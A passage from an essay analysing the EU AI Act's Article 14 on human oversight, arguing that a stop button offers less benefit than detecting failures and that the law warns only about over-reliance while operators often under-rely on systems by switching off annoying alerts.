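of failures. A perfect button would leave this figure at about 43%, while noticing 80% of failures would raise it to 57%. An inspector who checks only the button is therefore checking the part with the least room for improvement. The calculation also leaves out the harm from needless switch-offs.

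Defenders of the Act can reply that the stop button is only one of its safeguards. The Act also requires risk management, good data, documentation, logs, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and Article 14 presents oversight as especially important for the risks that remain after these measures. Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

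This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the law treats human oversight as a complete solution. A more accurate classifier fails less often, no matter who can turn it on or off. The reply is less convincing on human behaviour, since knowing about a bias does not necessarily correct it, and the operators of the simulated milk plant kept using manual control even when it was failing. Article 14 also mentions only over-reliance. In the records from hospitals, air traffic control and cars, people mostly turned systems off because the alerts annoyed them, which can make them miss a useful warning. A provider could warn every overseer about automation bias, as the Act requires, and still leave them unprepared for the opposite mistake of relying on the system too little.
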